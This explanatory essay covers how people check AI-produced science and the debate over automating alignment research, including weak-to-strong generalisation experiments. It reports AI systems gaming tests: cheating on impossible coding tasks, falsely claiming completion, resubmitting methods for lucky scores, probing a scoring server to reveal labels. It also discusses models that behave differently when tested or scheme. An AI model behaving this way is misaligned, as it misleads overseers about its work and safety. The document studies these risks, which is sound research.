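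GPT-5 Pro couldn't have looked up the result, because it was unpublished. But if the options were more killing or less, a guess would have been right about half the time. The result also doesn't confirm the mechanism. GPT-5 Pro had suggested that 2-DG changes both the sugars attached to proteins on the cells and the signals the cells receive. Either effect, or something else, could make the cells deadlier. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to block each effect in turn and see whether the benefit disappeared.

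A case involving Google's AI co-scientist, which proposes hypotheses but doesn't run experiments, was similar. In 2025, José Penadés and colleagues reported its suggestion that certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria by using tails from different viruses. His team had already found this in the laboratory but hadn't published it. In both cases the overseer caught no error, and checking took little work only because the experiments were finished. If the suggestions had come first, the laboratories would have had to decide which of many plausible ideas deserved months of work.

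### An enzyme system with no known function

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced a finding that involves several claims, each needing a different checker. The system is associated with a series of repeated DNA sequences that resemble CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. *Anthropic's Claude Discovers New Enzyme System* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that about 950 Claude agents searched more than 200,000 sequences and found the system in viruses that infect bacteria. One agent spotted the repeats by eye, according to *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026). Researchers then ran laboratory tests.

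Anyone with the sequences can easily confirm that the repeats exist. It is much harder to establish what the system does, and Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, reports that the company's own experts don't know. Anthropic's announcement compares the finding with earlier discoveries such as Taq polymerase, an enzyme from a hot-spring bacterium that laboratories use to copy DNA. Laboratories around the world test that enzyme again every time they use it, but nobody can test the new system this way until someone finds a use for it. CRISPR also began as an odd repeat in bacterial DNA, so the finding could still be important even though its function is unknown.

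Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, soon disputed the claim that the system was new. He told Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had told The New York Times in September that it didn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't read them.

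If Mestre is right, he caught a mistake about novelty that a literature search could not have found. He recognized the finding easily, but only because his team had already done the research. A reviewer outside the team could not have caught the mistake. The prompts and logs, but not a repeat of the laboratory tests, could help establish whether the agents worked with only high-level direction, as Anthropic says.

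### Cases that nobody writes up

Companies and scientists choose which cases to publish. Schwartz's account appeared on Anthropic's website, and several members of the Bubeck group work at OpenAI. Schwartz complains that earlier AI research systems often ran hundreds or thousands of trials and declared the best one interesting.

Sébastien Bubeck avoids part of this problem in his contribution to the collection. He gave GPT-5 Pro the first version of a mathematics paper and asked it to improve the main result. The model got more than halfway to the improvement in the paper's second version. He says this was his first experiment of the kind and he tried no other paper. One attempt can't establish a success rate, but readers know that he left out no failed attempts.

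Publishing more cases wouldn't reveal the errors that nobody caught. Schwartz can list only the mistakes he found, and others may remain in his paper. If an overseer accepts a wrong result, the case will look like a success until someone else notices the error.

Two overseers who work separately can estimate how many errors they have both missed. Suppose one finds ten errors in a report, the other finds eight, and four are on both lists. The second overseer found four of the first one's ten, or 40%. If the second overseer also found 40% of all the errors, there are 20 in total. Together they found 14, so about six remain. The estimate will be too low if both tend to find the same obvious errors, as the BMJ's reviewers did. Planting errors, as the journals did, measures more directly how often overseers miss them, although planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones.

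### More papers than reviewers can read

All of this checking needs people, and the number of papers is growing quickly. On 1 October 2026 the preprint server arXiv, where scientists post papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the cap a stopgap. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years to 40,363, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, the cap's first month.

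*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pools trials at medical journals. In one of those trials, reviewers without special training spent an average of 108.5 minutes on a manuscript. At that rate, reviewing every paper submitted to arXiv in October once would take about 76,000 hours, or a month's full-time work for nearly 440 people. If they did as well as the BMJ's reviewers, they would miss about 70% of the major errors.

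A cap slows the most prolific submitters, but it doesn't identify which papers are right or affect results that people keep on their own computers. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of AI agents a topic, access to papers and computing tools, and an instruction to keep making progress. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimization theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that reviewing it all fully would take them months. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Among those who saved time by using AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

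Gusev and Bernal Neira have found no major scientific error in the part they have checked so far, and a proof assistant has confirmed several of the results. How much we can infer about the rest depends on how much they checked and how they chose it. If they had picked 30 results at random and found no major errors, as many as one in ten of the others could still contain one.

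## The dispute over automating alignment research

Empirical science can tolerate reviewers who miss errors because later experiments expose many of them. Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, can't rely on this as much. Its central claim is that a new system is safe to use. If that claim is wrong, using the system could cause an irreversible disaster, so researchers have to judge the claim beforehand from indirect evidence.

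Some developers hope to hand much of alignment research to AI. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people study the next. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next system isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of its own). If the risk looks low enough, developers deploy that system, and it joins the work on its successor. Bowkis and colleagues argue that such an assessment could be convincing and badly wrong even if no agent tried to sabotage the research.

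### Judgments that people get wrong

Bowkis and colleagues' argument concerns fuzzy tasks, which lack the clear standards of crisp ones such as checking a proof. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to check. For example, almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though it is hard to specify exactly what makes the answer right. The paper focuses on fuzzy tasks where human judgment is systematically wrong, so adding more reviewers of the same kind wouldn't help.

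They argue that a safety assessment requires at least two such judgments. First, someone has to decide how well a system's answers on an honesty test predict its behaviour when it could do serious harm. Second, someone has to combine many results whose uncertainties are linked.

Alignment research almost certainly involves these judgments, but the evidence that people get them systematically wrong is mostly historical. For example, physicists in the 19th century widely believed in the aether, a medium supposed to carry light, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity forced them to give it up. Bowkis and colleagues cite no measured error rate for alignment researchers, and measuring one would require questions with known answers.

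The next premise is that agents trained on flawed human judgments will repeat the flaws, so their research will contain errors that human reviewers also miss. As evidence for part of this, the paper cites developers' reports that, when given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and that GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. These cases show that models can behave badly on hard tasks, but people caught them, so we can't infer from them how often similar behaviour would get past reviewers in alignment research.

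Human researchers make mistakes too, so the argument also depends on AI mistakes being harder to catch. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect this.

| Reason | How it would hide errors | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Training for approval | Training removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the others | Experiments with model judges; the main experiment with people is in dispute |
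| Unfamiliar mistakes | An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which tells the model under test what the test is for | Individual examples |
| Shared mistakes | Agents with the same weights and training data tend to err together | Measurements on other tasks, such as choosing the better of two responses |
| Volume | People have to review quickly and can't trace how the results depend on each other | A backlog of unread AI proofs in mathematics |
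| Arguments people can't follow | Nobody can find the faulty step | Mostly prediction |

People can still follow the agents' arguments in at least one project. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents invent methods for training AI models. The researchers spent far less time understanding and verifying the methods than they would have spent inventing them. They expect agents' ideas to be harder to verify if developers reward agents only for results.

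### Five studies with one assumption

An assessment can be wrong even when every study behind it is reported accurately. Suppose researchers start out thinking there is a one in five chance that a new system is unsafe. They run five studies of how it behaves when it seems to be unobserved. A safe system would pass every study, and an unsafe one would pass each study a quarter of the time. If the studies are independent, an unsafe system would pass all five only once in 1,024 times. After five passes, the probability that the system is unsafe would be

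$$\frac{0.2\times\frac{1}{1024}}{0.2\times\frac{1}{1024}+0.8}\approx\frac{1}{4{,}100}$$

But suppose the researchers assumed in all five studies that the system can't tell a test from real use. If that is false, an unsafe system can behave well in every test. The five passes are then no evidence of safety, and the chance that the system is unsafe is still one in five.

The researchers may not know that the assumption is false, but they can allow for the possibility. If they think there is a 10% chance that it is false, an unsafe system would pass all five studies about 10% of the time. The chance that the system is unsafe is then about one in 41, a hundred times the first estimate. Fifty more studies that relied on the same assumption would hardly reduce it. One more study of the same quality that didn't rely on the assumption would reduce it to about one in 160.

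Bowkis and colleagues give a similar example without numbers, in which ten papers all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. Some shared assumptions are easy to find, such as when two papers use the same technique, but others aren't. The connections between studies can also change. If a new system learned to influence its own training, every study that had ruled this out would become unreliable at the same time. Bowkis and colleagues say that debate and similar methods don't yet solve this problem, because they break a claim into parts but have no good way to recombine uncertain answers that depend on each other.

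One reader of the paper compared the problem to the pricing of mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis. Analysts had estimated how likely loans were to fail together using data from years when house prices only rose. Combining the same data more carefully wouldn't have corrected their estimates, because the mistake was in which years they considered. If this comparison holds, researchers also need people who will question the choice of evidence.

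Another reader thought the paper exaggerated the danger of overconfidence. People would know that AI research contained mistakes and would trust it less, so millions of AI papers might change their minds only as much as thousands of human ones. The main harm would then be wasted work. That would be much safer, but it depends on how people adjust their trust. Suppose the researchers in the example become more sceptical and assume that an unsafe system would pass each study half the time instead of a quarter. If they still treat the studies as independent, fifteen passes would lower their estimate of the chance that the system is unsafe to about one in 131,000, even though the possibility that the shared assumption is wrong should by itself keep it above one in 41. To avoid this error, they would have to discount the evidence as a whole, not just each study.

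There is also some evidence that people don't discount enough. Participants in a study by Recchia and colleagues knew that GPT-4 made mistakes but still grew more confident in its wrong answers. They were checking single answers, so professional researchers assessing a large body of work might be more careful.

A reader who works on testing physical AI systems argued that the part nobody can supervise is smaller than the paper suggests. Engineers can list the situations that matter, measure how many of them their tests cover and keep looking for ones they missed. Many failures then become ordinary test cases. The reader accepted that this doesn't solve the problem of combining linked evidence, and thought the hardest cases would be those where a system behaves differently because someone is testing it. The assumption in the five-study example fails in those cases.

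### Automating the checkable research first

Joe Carlsmith was more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, an essay published about a year before the Bowkis paper. He divides research by how people evaluate it. Some projects try to improve a number, such as how often a model cheats on its tasks. Others resemble ordinary biology or physics, where interpreting an experiment takes judgment but further experiments can test the interpretation. Conceptual research, his term for work such as philosophy or planning an overall safety strategy, can't be tested this way before people need to rely on it. People can only think and argue about it, and they have a fairly poor record of settling questions that way.

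Carlsmith proposes automating the research that experiments or formal methods can check, then using it to help with the conceptual part. Automated researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on methods of oversight, on what happens inside a model, and on how training for one task affects behaviour on another. People would then know more about when to trust an AI system's conceptual work. The systems would only need to match the best human experts, and work at that level should be easier to check than work far beyond it. He also expects companies to work hard on evaluation because they want to automate other sciences, though he worries that the results may come too late.

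Experiments since then support the first part of this plan, at least where success can be measured by a number. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known problems to fix in small open models. One was sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's false belief. The agents tried training methods and received scores on three to five benchmarks per problem. For all ten problems, the highest-scoring method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

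Experienced safety researchers had proposed ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

They also found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed the cases, but it was also the model behind the agents, so it could have missed some tricks that an independent checker would notice.

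These results don't contradict Bowkis and colleagues' argument. Chen and colleagues chose problems with benchmarks partly because of it, and they warn that their findings may not apply to research that is hard to supervise. Even on these problems, someone had to choose a suitable set of benchmarks, because the agents' methods didn't generalise when they worked on only one. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) similarly argues that agents can do many tasks with numerical scores, but that people still have to decide which scores are worth improving, and that it is hard to score whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

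*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) adds direct alignment work to Carlsmith's categories of empirical and conceptual research. Direct alignment work makes a particular system more aligned, for example by producing its training data. Cotton-Barratt argues for tracking the three types separately, partly because subtle misalignment in the automated systems could do different amounts of damage in each. People can question a wrong experimental result later, but bad training data may change the next system before anyone notices.

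Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet had used the audit scores to improve the data, so the result is weaker evidence about problems that the audit doesn't cover.

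The main disagreement is over how much of the final assessment people can handle themselves. Carlsmith accepts that combining different kinds of evidence into an accurate risk estimate takes some conceptual work, but he is cautiously optimistic that people can build trustworthy automated researchers without major conceptual advances. Bowkis and colleagues think even routine experiments involve judgments that affect the assessment, such as which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what an agent did. Chen and colleagues' benchmarks can't settle this, because nobody had to turn the scores into a probability that a system was safe.

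### How science reached truths nobody could check

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, looks to the history of science for ideas about oversight. Scientists have repeatedly reached truths that nobody knew or could verify when they started. He suggests asking how they did it and whether developers could train AI systems in similar ways.

Scientists can test some ideas directly, which in AI corresponds to rewarding a model when its answer turns out to be right. Peer review resembles training a model to satisfy a grader. Hubinger is sceptical of it because researchers in whole fields have learned to produce publishable results that others couldn't reproduce. He has more faith in people who care about a problem, work on it for years and share what they find, including their failures. He also likes markets, which can reward someone for a good idea before its results are in. In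 AI, this would mean training one model to make accurate forecasts, then rewarding other models for ideas that change those forecasts.

Bowkis and colleagues agree that science has corrected many of its mistakes, but they attribute this to repeated testing, which alignment researchers can't safely rely on for their most important claim. Forecasts don't entirely avoid this problem, because although it is easy to score a forecast that a new system will pass next month's audit, only a catastrophe could disprove a forecast that the system will never cause one, and by then it would be too late to correct the forecaster.

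Hubinger's example of scientists who care about a problem raises another difficulty. If science works mainly because many scientists are honest, developers would need more than copies of its institutions. They would also need AI systems that try to find and report the truth. Alignment research is supposed to establish, among other things, whether a system does this. Still, his comparison suggests training methods that don't depend entirely on a judge's approval, and researchers could test these methods on questions whose answers they already know.

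### Training on tasks that people can check

The main alternative to better checking is to train an AI system on tasks people can check and rely on it to do equally well on tasks they can't. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then asking it to design an experiment that reveals whether another model is honest. The tasks look alike, but if the existing tests measure honesty badly, a model could predict their results perfectly and still design a bad experiment.

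Models already do well at some fuzzy tasks, such as writing, which some people take as a sign that skills learned on checkable tasks will carry over to fuzzy ones. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people are good at judging writing, so developers can train for it directly. Human examples also help models connect checkable work with fuzzier skills. For instance, mathematicians explain their proofs in ordinary language, so a model can learn what a good explanation looks like. There will be fewer such examples for work that people can't do themselves.

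In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues introduced a way to study this called weak-to-strong generalisation. A weak model plays the part of the human and labels training examples, some of them wrongly. A stronger model learns from those labels. Researchers then measure how much of the gap between the two it makes up:

$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher}}$$

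Here "student" is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the weak model, "teacher" is the weak model's accuracy, and "ceiling" is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the correct labels. If the teacher is 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the strong model has recovered half the gap between teacher and ceiling.

Wen and colleagues asked nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 to improve this figure. The weak and strong models had to pick the better of two chat responses, and the strong one had about eight times as many parameters. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

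But the agents had help that wouldn't be available in a real case. They could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that held the right labels, and use the scores to choose among methods. Some also cheated, for example by changing a single prediction to see whether the score rose, which revealed the right label. In the coding version, agents ran the programs to find out whether they worked, which made the weak teacher unnecessary. The researchers hadn't predicted any of these tricks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, says the team detected and disqualified such entries.

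Tests on other tasks are better evidence of how useful the methods are. The best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The second-best recovered 75% in mathematics but made results worse in coding. When the researchers tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, it gave no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic describes that method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 78% of the gap on the original task, so the best method may not have been tested on that model.

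Other researchers have trained models on easy problems and tested them on hard ones. Some results from 2024 were encouraging. In one comparison, models trained on easy problems often did about as well on hard ones as models trained on hard problems from the same field. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found less transfer when it ranked problems by how well models did on them.

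The form of the task also matters. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on 802 of the simpler problems in its collection. All but one of the training methods improved performance on harder problems in the same form, consistent with what Sun and colleagues reported in 2024. When the same procedure appeared in a different form, training gave almost no benefit or made performance worse. Proofs and judgments about safety differ in much more than the number of steps, so improvement on harder problems of the same form is weak evidence that training on proofs would carry over to judgments about safety.

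In *Alignment is not solved*, a January 2026 post, Jan Leike of Anthropic reports little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although his team's oversight research focused on them for much of 2025. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks his team had labels for don't benefit from reasoning. He still thinks automated alignment research may not have to wait for a solution, because researchers can already measure progress in many areas, including weak-to-strong generalisation.

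Anthropic suggests that if agents found a method of weak-to-strong generalisation that worked across many subjects, developers could use it to train agents to evaluate research that is hard to verify. Confirming that this had worked would be difficult. To calculate how much of the gap a model has recovered, researchers need correct labels, both to test the student and to find the ceiling, and they don't have correct labels for judgments that people get systematically wrong. A student that had learned to judge safety well and one that had learned to copy its teacher's mistakes could both look successful if people scored them using the same mistaken labels.

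Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments in which somebody knows the answer. Non-experts could supervise an agent on questions that experts can judge reliably. Researchers could also give an agent the notes and code from a project that finished after the agent's training cutoff, then see whether it reaches the conclusions that later work supported. These tests could show that a training method fails to generalise. Success would be harder to interpret, because people have already solved the test problems, and the method might still fail on problems that no human expert can judge.
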